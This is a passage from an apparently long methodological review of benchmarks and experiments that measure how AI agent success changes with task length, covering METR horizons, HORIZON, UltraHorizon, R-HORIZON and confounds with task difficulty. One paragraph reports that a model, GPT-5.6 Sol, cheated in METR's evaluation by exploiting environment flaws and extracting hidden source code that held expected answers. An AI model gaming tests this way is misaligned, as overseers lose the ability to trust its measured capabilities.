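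To check whether extra rounds simply give the model more tries at problems it can already solve occasionally, the researchers selected problems that the untrained model had failed in all 256 separate attempts. Given 16 tries of 16 rounds each, the untrained model solved 20% of these problems at least once, and the trained model solved nearly 35%. This is good evidence that rounds of summary and reasoning can help models solve harder problems, but it is not conclusive for the untrained model, which again had 256 rounds of reasoning in total. If it solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average, it has a 60% chance of failing all of the first 256 attempts and a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256.

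### Longer tasks or longer runs

Of these studies, only the workflow experiments show what happens when the task itself gets longer. Changing what the agent saw let it extrapolate to longer tasks, but building the most successful view required knowing the answer. The view that a real harness could build recovered much of the lost step accuracy but few of the lost task completions.

*IterResearch* measures interaction scaling. It used the same questions at every cap, and nobody knows the fewest steps each one requires. A question that took the agent 80 rounds might have a five-step solution that it was slow to find. The result does show that the agent can keep working usefully for longer than any run in its training, which it would also need to do on a task that required more steps.

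*Reasoning Cache* studies a setting less like agent tasks. Its extra rounds mostly revisit the same problem, and in the paper's classification of how the model used its summaries, the most common use was to verify an earlier result. Agents on long tasks have to move on to new steps, and an early mistake may already have changed a file or a database by the time they check it.

How well a condensed input works on longer tasks also depends on how much the agent has to remember. A running total takes only a few characters, however many steps the agent has taken. But to spot repeated codes, as in Serval's record-keeping task, the agent needs every code so far, so an accurate condensed input would have to grow with the task. Unless the agent can store the list elsewhere and look codes up, a harness that keeps the input at a fixed size will eventually have to leave out codes the agent may need.

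## Benchmarks that compare success across task lengths

Most benchmarks test released models, and the length of the tasks those models were trained on is unknown. The results therefore show how success varies with task length, but not whether the models can handle tasks longer than those in their training. The benchmarks also measure length in different ways, which makes their results hard to compare.

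### Four measures of length

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* introduces a benchmark called HORIZON and measures task length by the number of actions required. For example, finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 on a shopping site takes eight actions. But the paper's charts plot success against extension level, the number of main subtasks in a task. The same level means different amounts of work in different domains, because an extra level might add one or two permission checks to an operating-system task, two or three filters to a database query, or a second errand to a website task.

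METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page of current results, measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. This allows comparisons between very different tasks, but work that is slow for a person may take an agent only a few actions. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, found that document-processing tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes can take an agent as few as 4 to 8 tool calls, while programming tasks that take a person the same time take an agent 15 to 25.

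| Measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Required actions | Some actions are much harder than others |
| Extension level | A level adds different amounts of work in different domains |
| Human time | Slow work for a person may need few actions from an agent |
| Steps taken | The number depends on the agent's own mistakes |

The measures also treat bundles of separate jobs differently. METR counts 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people or many copies of a model could share the work. HORIZON counts three unrelated questions about an online shop as a level-3 task if one agent has to answer them all in one run. Such a bundle tests whether an agent can keep going, but a harness could avoid the long run by starting a new one for each question.

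### Adding subtasks and hidden rules

HORIZON lengthens tasks in two ways. Depth extension inserts extra steps that the agent cannot skip into an existing task. Breadth extension joins several tasks, so the required number of actions is

H(s) = H₁ + H₂ + … + H_s + ε(s)

where H₁ to H_s are the lengths of the separate tasks and ε(s) is the extra work of switching between them and checking that one has not disturbed another.

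The researchers tested GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet on more than 700 tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated pair of robot arms. Success on website tasks collapsed after very few extensions. Operating-system and database tasks held up for longer before a sharp drop. The robot tasks declined steeply from the start:

| | Shortest tasks | Second level | Third level | Longest tasks |
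|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 92.6% | 40.7% | 25.9% | 7.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 96.3% | 25.9% | 11.1% | 3.7% |

If the levels contain one to four equally hard subtasks, the constant-error baseline for GPT-5-mini is 86%, 79% and 74% at the three longer levels, far above its measured success rates. But the robot agent writes its whole plan in advance and gets no feedback while the simulator carries it out. One badly placed cube can ruin the rest of the plan, and an agent that looked between moves might notice the mistake. These results are therefore weak evidence about agents that receive an observation after every action.

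The robot sample is also small. All eight percentages are multiples of 1/27, which suggests nine tasks per level with three runs each, and one of them had a standard deviation of 23 points between runs. For the website and operating-system tasks, the researchers started from tasks that GPT-5-mini had already completed in a baseline run. This confirms that the short versions are solvable, but it also makes the curves start near 100%. Success on a typical set of tasks would start lower, so it could not drop as far.

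*UltraHorizon* lengthens a task by adding things to discover. In one of its three environments, an agent moves around a grid of letters and has to work out each letter's hidden effect on its score or energy. The researchers varied the number of letters from one to five, set no limit on exploration, and scored GLM-4.5 on the share of these effects it identified.

| Hidden rules | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
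|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 34.4% | 14.1% | 9.4% | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Rules identified in 32 runs (implied) | 11 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The paper concludes that the length of the task, rather than the difficulty of each rule, is probably the main obstacle. The second row of the table is evidence against this. That row assumes 32 runs per level, as in the benchmark's other tests of this model, and under that assumption the percentages match whole numbers of rules exactly. The agent found the same total number of rules at every level from two rules to five, and its score fell only because the researchers divided that total by a larger number of rules. The agent also failed about two-thirds of the time when there was only one rule to find, so the individual rules were hard for it even without the added length.

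### Which failures become more common

A language model sorted HORIZON's failed runs into seven categories: environment problems, misread instructions, false assumptions, bad plans, forgotten constraints, accumulated errors and lack of memory. These labels are the basis for the finding that planning and memory failures come to dominate as tasks get longer.

Two experts first labelled 40 failed runs independently, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.61. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

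κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The model's agreement with one human annotator on 40 runs was 0.84, surprisingly higher than the agreement between two experts. The researchers had calibrated the model's labelling, so its labels may reflect how that annotator separated the categories, and a second expert might have disagreed with both. The sample was also small, with only about six runs per category.

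The paper's main chart of failure types groups the runs by domain and pools all lengths, so it shows which failures are common but not how the mix changes with length. Forgotten constraints, lack of memory and false assumptions together make up 27.5% of failures in that chart, so memory problems are a minority even in a benchmark designed around long tasks. Some increase in memory failures with length also follows from how they are defined, because an agent can only lose information through a full context window if the run is long enough to fill it.

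### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An agent that completes half of all long tasks might complete the same half every time, or complete any given task about half the time. The difference matters to people who rely on the agent, but Khanal and colleagues argue that benchmarks obscure it by reporting only pass@1, the success rate of single attempts. They propose also reporting pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at the same task.

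If p is the chance of success on one attempt at a given task, pass^k for that task is pᵏ. If p is 50% for every task in a set, pass^3 is 12.5%. If the agent instead always completes half of the tasks and never completes the others, pass@1 is still 50%, but pass^3 is also 50%. GPT-4o fell between these two cases on customer-service tasks from an earlier benchmark, τ-bench, with a pass@1 of 61% and a pass^8 of 25%. With an equal chance of success on every task, its pass^8 would have been only 2%, so many of its successes were repeatable.

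Khanal and colleagues tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing, with three attempts at each task in each of two harnesses. The table shows the average results in the simpler harness.

| Human time | Up to 5 minutes | 5–30 minutes | 30–120 minutes | Over 120 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempts that succeeded | 76.3% | 59.8% | 50.5% | 52.1% |

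The results give only pass@1, so they do not show whether the gap between pass@1 and pass^k grows with task length. Based on the averages, pass^3 could be from 44% to 76% on the shortest tasks and from 14% to 52% on the longest, depending on how the successes are spread over the tasks. The three attempts at each task would be enough to calculate pass^3.

Khanal and colleagues report the ratio of the variance in outcomes on long tasks to the variance on short ones. The four strongest models had ratios of about 2.4 to 2.6, and the weakest had 0.26. Khanal and colleagues describe high variability on long tasks as a sign of a capable model. But the variance of a pass-or-fail outcome is p × (1 − p), where p is the success rate, and it is largest when p is 50%. Variance therefore rises when a model's success rate drops from 93% to 83%, and falls when it drops from 18% to 5%. This formula alone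 gives ratios of 2.2 for DeepSeek V3, 1.26 for Qwen3 32B and 0.31 for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with reported values of 2.49, 1.26 and 0.26. The ratio thus mostly reflects average success rates and adds little information about consistency.

Performance depended more on the type of task than on how long the task takes a person. From the shortest tasks to the longest, a score that gives credit for finished subtasks fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in programming, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. It would explain this difference if performance depends on the number of actions and long document tasks need few of them.

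Khanal and colleagues also argue that success falls faster than a constant error rate would predict. They assume that a 30–120-minute task is equivalent to four short ones, so they raise Qwen3 30B's short-task success rate to the fourth power. This predicts 33% success on the longer tasks, but the model achieved 22%. However, eight of the ten models did better than the same calculation predicts. The factor of four is also a guess, since the longer tasks take people at least six times as long as the short ones.

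They also found that the best models have the most "meltdowns", or descents into incoherent behaviour. DeepSeek V3 had one in 19% of its runs on the longest tasks, while most of the models had none. The detector flags a meltdown when the last five tool calls are varied enough, which in practice requires at least four different tools. It would never flag an agent stuck repeating one call, although the term is meant to cover looping too. The result may only show that stronger models use a wider range of tools.

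The second harness also let the agent write notes, which then appeared in every prompt. None of the ten models did better on long tasks with the notes, and Kimi K2.5's partial-credit score fell by 0.14. This harness added the notes to the full history, whereas the more successful designs in *IterResearch* and *Reasoning Cache* discarded the history and kept the notes.

### METR's time horizon

METR fits a curve to each model's results, with human time on a logarithmic scale:

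P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / T)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, β sets how steeply P falls as t increases, and T is the 50% horizon, since P is one half when t equals T. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each agent attempts each task six times. For most tasks, METR pays skilled people to do the work and averages the times of those who succeed.

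METR puts GPT-5's 50% horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the suite has few very long tasks, that the human times for them are often estimates, and that the best models now complete most of the suite. METR (2026) had already acknowledged the shortage of hard enough tasks when it enlarged the suite in January, and it later warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

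METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), includes much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR originally estimated a doubling time of seven months for 2019 to 2024.

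The update also includes tasks that depend on judgement, and models did worse on these. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of them useful. A week-long horizon therefore applies to tasks like those in the main suite, which are self-contained and have checkable results. METR's human workers also start each task without background knowledge of the project, so an employee who knows the code would often be faster.

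Cheating has also made horizon estimates less certain. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes exploited flaws in the test environment, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness, and the estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated.

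A 50% horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work without help. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A rising horizon also does not show that models have become better at extrapolating. A roughly fivefold reduction in a constant error rate would produce the increase from about 2.3 to 12 hours, and developers may also have trained the later model on longer tasks.

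### Half-lives and geometric decline

Ord's half-life model assumes a constant failure rate, which gives a simpler curve than METR's:

P(success) = 2^(−t / T)

where T is the half-life. The formula has one adjustable number where METR's curve has two.

The two curves agree fairly well on short tasks but differ on long ones. METR's measured 80% horizons are a sixth to a quarter as long as its 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between about 0.77 and 1.

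| Task length | Constant half-life | METR's curve, β = 1 | METR's curve, β = 0.77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 91% | 86% |
| The 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times the 50% horizon | 6% | 20% | 25% |
| Ten times the 50% horizon | 0.1% | 9% | 14% |

An agent that follows METR's curve fails more often on short tasks than the half-life model predicts and succeeds more often on long ones. With β = 1, the implied failure rate at time t is 1 / (T + t), which falls to half its initial value by the 50% horizon, T. Ord accepted a declining rate of this kind in 2026, and Zhao then showed that one can't tell from such a curve whether the rate declines within any single task.

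METR's results for GPT-5 show why this objection matters. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to its 50% horizon, the agent succeeded in all six attempts on about a third of the tasks and failed in all six on another third. If it had an even chance on every attempt, it would succeed in all six on fewer than 2% of the tasks. Whether GPT-5 completes a two-hour task therefore depends much more on which task it is than on chance errors along the way. The half-life is a useful summary of performance across a set of tasks, but it does not describe a constant risk of failure during each minute of a task.

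Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested the constant-error baseline, measuring task length in required steps. The paper calls this kind of decline geometric and writes r for the reliability of a single step. Nine models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, attempted four kinds of synthetic task over 10,664 runs: tracking account balances, following a changing variable among distractions, applying a series of edits to a short text, and following a hidden chain of links by calling a tool at each one.

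Mittal fitted three shapes of curve to each combination of model and task, and the geometric one fitted best in 28 of 36. It did not fit the strongest models on the chain of links, where their success fell off a cliff:

| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |

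If Qwen2.5-72B's error rate per step were constant, its 87% success rate at 8 steps would fall to about 76% at 16. Judging by the percentages, each cell appears to cover only 15 runs, but that is enough to rule out a true rate of 76%. Mittal also reports that the share of correct steps in long runs fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. Earlier mistakes may explain part of this drop, since a wrong account balance makes later balances wrong even if the model does each new sum correctly.

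Mittal tested whether the number of steps or the amount of text causes the decline by giving models the same operations in three ways: one per turn with the full history, one per turn with a shortened history, or all in a single prompt. Each doubling of length multiplied the odds of success by about 0.64 with the full history (a log-odds slope of −0.44), 0.50 with the shortened history (−0.69) and 0.67 with the single prompt (−0.40). The shortened history was significantly worse than the full one, while the difference between the full history and the single prompt could be chance.

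Mittal's experiment supports only the claim that this way of shortening the history did harm. Mittal draws a broader conclusion, that agents fail because of the number of steps and not the length of the context. But cutting the history also removes information, and a model can't follow a variable if the harness has deleted its last value. Shortening helped when Sinha and colleagues tried it on a running sum, where the latest total contains everything the model needs.

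The slopes also conflict with the geometric model. If success at some length is p, the model predicts p² at twice the length, and the odds change by a factor of

[p² / (1 − p²)] ÷ [p / (1 − p)] = p / (1 + p)

This is never more than one half, so the slope can never be shallower than −0.69, and no single value of r can produce a slope of −0.44. Mittal got these slopes by pooling all the models and three of the tasks. Mixing easy and hard cases can flatten a curve, so the geometric model may still hold for individual models. The slopes do not measure any one model's reliability.

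Another set of figures in the paper is inconsistent. Mittal projects 42% success on 8-step tasks and 24% on 100-step tasks from an average r of 0.61, but 0.61⁸ is about 2% and 0.61¹⁰⁰ is practically zero. The projections are not sound estimates of how agents perform on real tasks.

### Why steps taken is a poor measure of length

All of these curves use a measure of length that is fixed before the agent starts. Run length is easier to record, but it depends partly on when the agent decides to stop. *UltraHorizon* shows how much run length can vary. In its fixed setting, the agent must take 25 or 50 steps in the environment before it can submit an answer. In its free setting, it can submit at any time. In both settings, writing notes and running calculations count as tool calls but not as steps.

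In the environment where agents infer how hidden rules transform strings of letters, Qwen3-235B averaged 99 tool calls in the fixed setting and 25 in the free one, and its score dropped by 6.4 points, apparently because it stopped too soon. In a simulated genetics laboratory, DeepSeek-V3 went from 71 calls to 12 and scored slightly higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained about four points in both the laboratory and the grid when it could choose when to stop. The paper suggests that the fixed number of steps had been too restrictive, but Gemini made fewer tool calls in the free setting, so more exploration is unlikely to explain its gains.

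The researchers also gave GLM-4.5 between 25 and 150 steps. Its score on the grid peaked at 7.3 out of 100 with 125 steps and was 6.6 with 150, a difference of about one identified rule across 32 runs. In the laboratory, it did best when given the fewest steps. The agent made better use of extra steps when the researchers cleared its history as the context window was nearly full and had it reread its own notes.

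Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks that each require 10 steps, and each run is capped at 50 steps. It completes 70 of the tasks in 10 to 20 steps and fails the other 30 after reaching the cap. If the runs are grouped by steps taken, the short runs have a 100% success rate and the long runs 0%. A chart of these results would make the agent appear to fail on longer tasks, although all the tasks were the same length.

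If the agent instead gave up after five steps on the 30 tasks it could not do, the same chart would show success rising with length. Leaving out the failed runs doesn't help, because the chart would then show only how many steps the agent takes when it succeeds. Khanal and colleagues estimate in advance how many tool calls a correct solution to each task needs, and compare this with the number the agent makes. Grouping tasks by that estimate keeps the agent's unnecessary calls from counting toward task length, and the ratio of actual to expected calls shows how far the agent exceeds the estimate.

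## Separating length from difficulty and variety

When researchers fix a task's length before the run starts, the extra steps an agent takes because of its mistakes don't count toward that length. But longer tasks usually differ from shorter ones in other ways, and any of these differences can lower the success rate. To isolate the effect of length, researchers need to measure how much step accuracy changes when only the number of steps changes.

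### What else changes in longer tasks

The table lists six common differences, the way each one biases an estimate of the harm done by length, and a control for it.

| What changes in longer tasks | Estimated harm from length | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Steps get harder | Too high | Use equally hard steps at every length |
| New kinds of step appear | Too high | Put every kind of step in the short training tasks |
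| Steps depend more on one another | Too high | Test the same steps with and without the dependence |
| Inputs get larger | Too high | Pad the short tasks, or keep the input one size throughout |
| Task families change | Too high or too low | Compare lengths within each family |
| Each length has less training data | Too high | Match the training data across lengths |

A longer task is more likely to contain a kind of step that the agent never practised. Suppose 5% of steps are of this kind, and the agent always gets them wrong but gets every other step right. It then completes 77% of 5-step tasks and 13% of 40-step tasks, the same as if it made errors at random on 5% of steps. Training on a few short examples of the missing kind would fix the problem without any practice on long tasks. Sorting the errors by kind of step would show that they all come from the unpractised kind.

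Dependence between steps matters most when the score gives partial credit. An agent that makes one mistake in ten independent lookups still gets nine right. If each lookup needs the previous result, the same mistake can make every later one wrong.

Padding short tasks to match the input size of long ones works only if the padding leaves the choice itself unchanged. Nie and colleagues added filler inside an existing table on four-operation workflows, and their model still chose correctly at least 96% of the time. In an earlier version, the padding came as a new table with its own name, and accuracy was only 75–80%. (The irrelevant tables in their later test did little harm, so the effect of a new table evidently depends on the details.)

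The mix of task types can bias estimates of length's effect in either direction. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, 24% of runs on website tasks succeeded, compared with 42% on robot tasks. If a benchmark's longest tasks were mostly on websites, success would fall as tasks got longer even if length did no harm. If they were mostly robot tasks, the higher success rate could hide a real decline.

### A mixture of easy and hard tasks

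Pooling easy and hard tasks can make an agent seem to hold up better over long tasks than it does. Suppose that at every length, the agent has a step accuracy of 0.99 on half the tasks and 0.80 on the other half, and never repairs its errors.

| Tasks | Success at 1 step | Success at 10 steps | Success at 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (0.99) | 99% | 90% | 82% |
| Hard (0.80) | 80% | 11% | 1% |
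| Equal mixture | 89.5% | 51% | 41% |

Success on the mixture of easy and hard tasks falls from 89.5% to 51% over the first nine added steps, which implies a per-step accuracy of about 0.94. Over the next ten it falls only to 41%, which implies about 0.98. The implied accuracy rises with task length, even though no step got easier, because the agent has already failed most of the hard tasks by step 10 and the later part of the curve mainly reflects the easy ones.

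This apparent improvement can occur even when the agent becomes less accurate at later steps. If the error rate on the easy tasks rose by half after step 10, from 1% to 1.5%, the mixture would still succeed 39% of the time at 20 steps. The implied step accuracy for steps 11 to 20 would be about 0.975, above the 0.94 for the earlier steps.

Correct-prefix tests avoid the problem because they score a step at every later position, even in tasks where the agent has already made a mistake. In this example, they would give 89.5% at every position. Repeated attempts at each task also help by showing which tasks are hard. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) used results for 22 models that each tried 108 tool-use tasks three times. In 515 of the 2,376 combinations of model and task, some attempts succeeded and others failed, and neither the model's ability nor the task's difficulty can explain those differences.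 However, the task's length is also the same in all three attempts, so this comparison cannot show how the agent would perform on a longer version.

Task difficulty can also be mistaken for a sign that a run is failing. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) examined programs that predict whether an agent's current run will fail. The usual score, AUROC, is the chance that a failed run gets a higher risk rating than a successful one, so guessing scores 0.5. A predictor given each task's difficulty but no data from the run scored up to 0.945. Among runs by the same agent on the same task, it did no better than chance. A signal that appears to track an agent's decline over a long run may likewise reflect task difficulty instead.

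### Long tasks with harder steps

Suppose the agent's step accuracy is 0.98 on 10-step tasks but 0.95 on 20-step tasks, because the steps in the longer tasks are harder. The agent completes 82% of the short tasks and 36% of the long ones. Based on its accuracy on the short tasks, the constant-error baseline predicts 67% at 20 steps. The harder steps cause this 31-point shortfall, but it could be mistaken for a failure to extrapolate to longer tasks.

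| Steps | 10-step tasks | 20-step tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Easier (0.98) | 82% | 67% |
| Harder (0.95) | 60% | 36% |

A benchmark that uses the harder steps only in long tasks leaves the lower left cell of this table empty. Measuring it would show 60% success, and the baseline would predict 36% at 20 steps, which is what the agent achieved. The extra steps gave the agent more chances to fail, but its accuracy on each step did not depend on task length.

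The size of a fix is a poor guide to its difficulty for agents. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, studied 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on the same 500 software bugs. Twelve of the bugs that no agent fixed needed changes to ten lines or fewer in a single file. These fixes averaged 4.75 lines, compared with 3.76 for the 25 equally simple-looking bugs that every agent fixed. The best agent found the right file in all twelve cases but lacked some understanding of how the software fitted together.

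In the same study, an agent's failed runs tended to be longer than its successful ones across different tasks, but when different agents worked on the same task, longer runs were more likely to succeed. The usual finding that long runs fail more often was therefore largely a result of task difficulty. The same-task comparison is also confounded, because stronger agents may simply work for longer.

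### Length and task family in ScienceWorld

Length is hard to separate from difficulty and variety in tasks that researchers did not design for that purpose, such as those in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. Nie and colleagues sorted ScienceWorld tasks by the length of a known solution, which may not be the shortest one. They compared a 27-billion-parameter model trained only on short tasks with one trained on a mixture of lengths. They trained each model three times with different random seeds and tested it on ten new tasks per length.

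Step agreement in the table is correct-prefix accuracy, scored against the known solution.

| Test tasks | Short-only: step agreement | Short-only: completed | Mixed: step agreement | Mixed: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short (up to 24 actions) | 87.02% | 26/30 | 81.89% | 13/30 |
| Medium (25–40) | 65.40% | 15/30 | 82.96% | 9/30 |
| Long (41–100) | 65.64% | 5/30 | 80.67% | 5/30 |
| All | 69.83% | 46/90 | 81.61% | 27/90 |

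After training only on short tasks, the model completed 26 of 30 runs on short tasks and 5 of 30 on long ones. But the short test tasks were all about mixing chemicals, freezing or melting, while six of the ten medium tasks and four of the ten long ones were about boiling or growing plants.

The mix of task families could account for the whole drop from short to medium tasks. Four of the ten medium tasks, or 12 runs, were about freezing or melting. The model had 15 successes in total, so it could have completed all 12 of those runs.

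Differences in task family cannot account for the fall in success from short to long tasks. Six of the long tasks came from the same three families as the short ones, and at most five of the 18 runs on those six tasks succeeded. Within these families, success therefore fell from 87% on short tasks to 28% or less on long ones. Even if all four failures on short tasks were in one family, weighting the families equally would only lower the 87% to 78%.

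This still doesn't show that length was the cause. A longer melting task may involve kinds of steps that a shorter one doesn't, such as finding another source of heat. The step cap was also 100 for every task, which left far fewer spare actions on the long ones. Step agreement fell by more than 21 points from short to medium tasks but no further on long ones, which fits unfamiliar steps better than accuracy that falls steadily as tasks get longer.

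More surprisingly, the mixed-length training raised step agreement from 69.83% to 81.61% but lowered completions from 46 to 27 out of 90. This is partly because the two measures weight tasks differently. A long task has many more steps than a short one, so overall step agreement mostly reflects medium and long tasks, where mixed training raised it. Each task counts once towards completions, and mixed training halved the number of short tasks completed.

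That cannot be the full explanation, because on medium tasks agreement rose by almost 18 points while completions fell from 15 to 9. Step agreement is a poor measure of ability here. If every mismatch were fatal, a model with 87% agreement would complete about 6% of 20-step tasks, but this one completed 87% of the short set. Many mismatches must have been harmless alternatives or mistakes the model could repair.

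Mixed training may have taught the model to copy the known solutions more closely without making it better at continuing from its own actions. In free runs, the simulator failed to recognise about 10% of the model's commands after mixed training, compared with 4% after short-only training. Step agreement also stopped predicting success. After short-only training, runs succeeded 73% of the time on tasks with at least 80% agreement and 36% of the time on other tasks. After mixed training, the success rates were 30% and 29%.

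The two training runs also differed in how often they repeated each example. The short-only set had 218 actions from 11 tasks, while the mixed set had 1,170 actions from 39 tasks. At eight examples per update, 100 updates would cover the short-only set three or four times but the mixed set less than once. The mixed model may therefore have had less practice on short tasks, which would help explain its worse results on them.

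*h1* found a similar effect in its chains of arithmetic problems. Training on a random mixture of lengths cut success on chains of two from 35% to 13%. Lengthening the chains in stages, with the same amount of computation, raised it from 35% to 59%, so the order of the training lengths can matter as much as the lengths themselves.

### Chaining problems of known difficulty

*R-HORIZON* (2025) controls for difficulty by building long tasks out of problems that a model has also attempted one at a time. It replaces an essential number in each problem with a formula based on the previous answer:

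number needed = previous answer + (original number − correct previous answer)

In one chain, the answer to the first problem is 809, and the second problem, which originally described a 4-hour walk, now gives the walk's duration in hours as that answer minus 805. A model that solves the first problem correctly therefore works with the original numbers in the second. *h1* passes answers along in a way that can produce more awkward numbers, so it cannot rule out the effect of harder arithmetic as fully.

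A chain counts as correct only if every answer in it is right. If chaining added no difficulty, the success rate would be the product of the model's success rates on the separate problems:

predicted accuracy = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

When the problems in each chain are chosen at random, raising the average single-problem score to the power n gives nearly the same prediction. Each chain then contains both easy and hard problems, so the bias from mixing easy and hard tasks disappears. The predictions below use this shortcut. AIME is a competition for American school students, and MATH500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems.

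| Model and problems | One problem | Chain length | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2025 | 87.3% | 5 | 51% | 24.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, AIME 2025 | 92.3% | 5 | 67% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, AIME 2024 | 93.7% | 5 | 72% | 69.2% |
| R1-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 93.6% | 8 | 59% | 11.8% |

In three of the four rows, the model solved less than half as many chains as predicted. These gaps are too large for the shortcut to explain. However, the MATH500 chains use only the 257 problems with suitable numbers, which may be somewhat harder or easier than the full set.

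The two Qwen3 rows are harder to explain. The model did almost equally well on single problems from both years, but on chained problems its success was close to the predicted rate in one case and less than half of it in the other. Each set has only 28 usable problems for 30 chains, so the result depends partly on how the hardest problems were distributed among the chains. The model may also have memorised more of the older competition.

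Some of the loss comes from having to solve several problems in one reply, and some from the links between them. R1-Qwen-7B scored below the prediction when given several unconnected MATH500 problems at once, and lower still when the problems were linked.

Few of the errors were in the calculations linking one problem to the next. As chains got longer, most of the added errors were ordinary problem-solving mistakes, and models also often stopped before answering every problem. *R-HORIZON* found that models spent too much of their reasoning on the early problems and that, when they checked their work, they mostly checked only the current problem.

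The links between problems do not always force a model to use its earlier answers. Models often got the last problem right after getting an earlier one wrong, even though carrying the wrong number forward should have made the last problem unsolvable. *R-HORIZON* suggests that the models had seen the original problems in training. Restoring the original numbers keeps the difficulty fixed, but it also lets a model answer from memory, so the measured gap may understate how much true dependence lowers performance.

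*R-HORIZON* also trained R1-Qwen-7B with reinforcement learning on chains of different lengths. Chains of eight were longer than any used in this training, so the table shows a form of length extrapolation within a single reply.

| Training | One problem | Chains of eight: predicted | Chains of eight: measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 59% | 11.8% |
| Single problems | 95.6% | 70% | 8.4% |
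| Chains of two | 95.4% | 69% | 21.4% |
| Chains of four | 94.6% | 64% | 50.6% |

Training on single problems made the model slightly better at single problems but no better at chains. Training on chains of four raised its performance on chains of eight most of the way to the predicted level. The chain-trained model may have practised on more problems in total, but it was no better at single ones, so the gain must have come from learning to handle several linked problems in one reply.

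### A design that isolates length

A cleaner experiment would use tasks generated to have the same proportion of each kind of step at every length, as Kim and colleagues aimed to do with their identical-rule puzzles. Researchers can check whether later steps are harder by testing a model trained at the full length. In the table workflows of Nie and colleagues, the first adapter trained on sixteen operations made all 80 choices correctly in the first four steps and 237 of 240 in the later ones. The later steps were almost as easy for a model trained on them, so the much lower accuracy of the adapter trained on four operations must have another cause.

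A model has no memory beyond its input, so if its inputs at step 3 and step 300 were identical, it would have the same chance of choosing correctly at both. Length can therefore affect step accuracy only through what the model reads, and matching the inputs completely would remove the effect being measured. Researchers have to decide which differences in the input count as part of length, such as the record of completed steps, and match everything else, such as the amount of irrelevant text and the number of options.

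Researchers cannot match training exposure in every respect either. Nie and colleagues trained their smaller models on equal numbers of actions at every length, which meant using fewer of the longer workflows. For the 27-billion-parameter model, they used 200 workflows at each length. As a result, the sixteen-operation version trained on eight times as many examples as the four-operation version, counting repeats, and nearly thirteen times as many tokens. The practical solution is to run the experiment twice, once with equal numbers of actions and once with equal numbers of workflows, and to trust only results that appear in both.

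Researchers should test each model on the same tasks both with correct prefixes and in free runs, to show whether its own mistakes cause any fall in accuracy. A third test could restore the correct state halfway through a 16-step task and let the agent finish alone. The agent would take eight steps, as on an 8-step task, but would start from a later and less familiar position. Comparing its accuracy on those steps with its accuracy on an 8-step task would separate the effect of that position from the effect of taking more steps.

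The whole procedure needs to be repeated with several training seeds. Nie and colleagues' sixteen-operation adapters differed across seeds by as many as 14 completions on the same 50 workflows. Since the tasks were identical, testing on more of them would not have removed the difference. A researcher who used only one seed could easily mistake a gap of this size for an effect of length.

Experiments that isolate length give up a good deal of realism. They need tasks with known correct actions, which excludes most work where an agent has to decide what to do as well as how to do it. They also remove the hard steps, unfamiliar situations and growing records that make real long jobs difficult. Someone choosing an agent for a week-long software project needs to know how often it will finish, whatever causes its failures. These experiments can't measure that, but they can help a developer decide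 whether to train on longer tasks or on more varied short ones.

In an existing simulator such as ScienceWorld, which supplies known solutions, researchers could start an agent at several points along the same long task and let it finish from each. The task family and the final steps would stay the same while the number of remaining steps varied. This would remove the differences between task families, but it would not fully separate length from difficulty, because earlier starts would add different steps as well as more of them.
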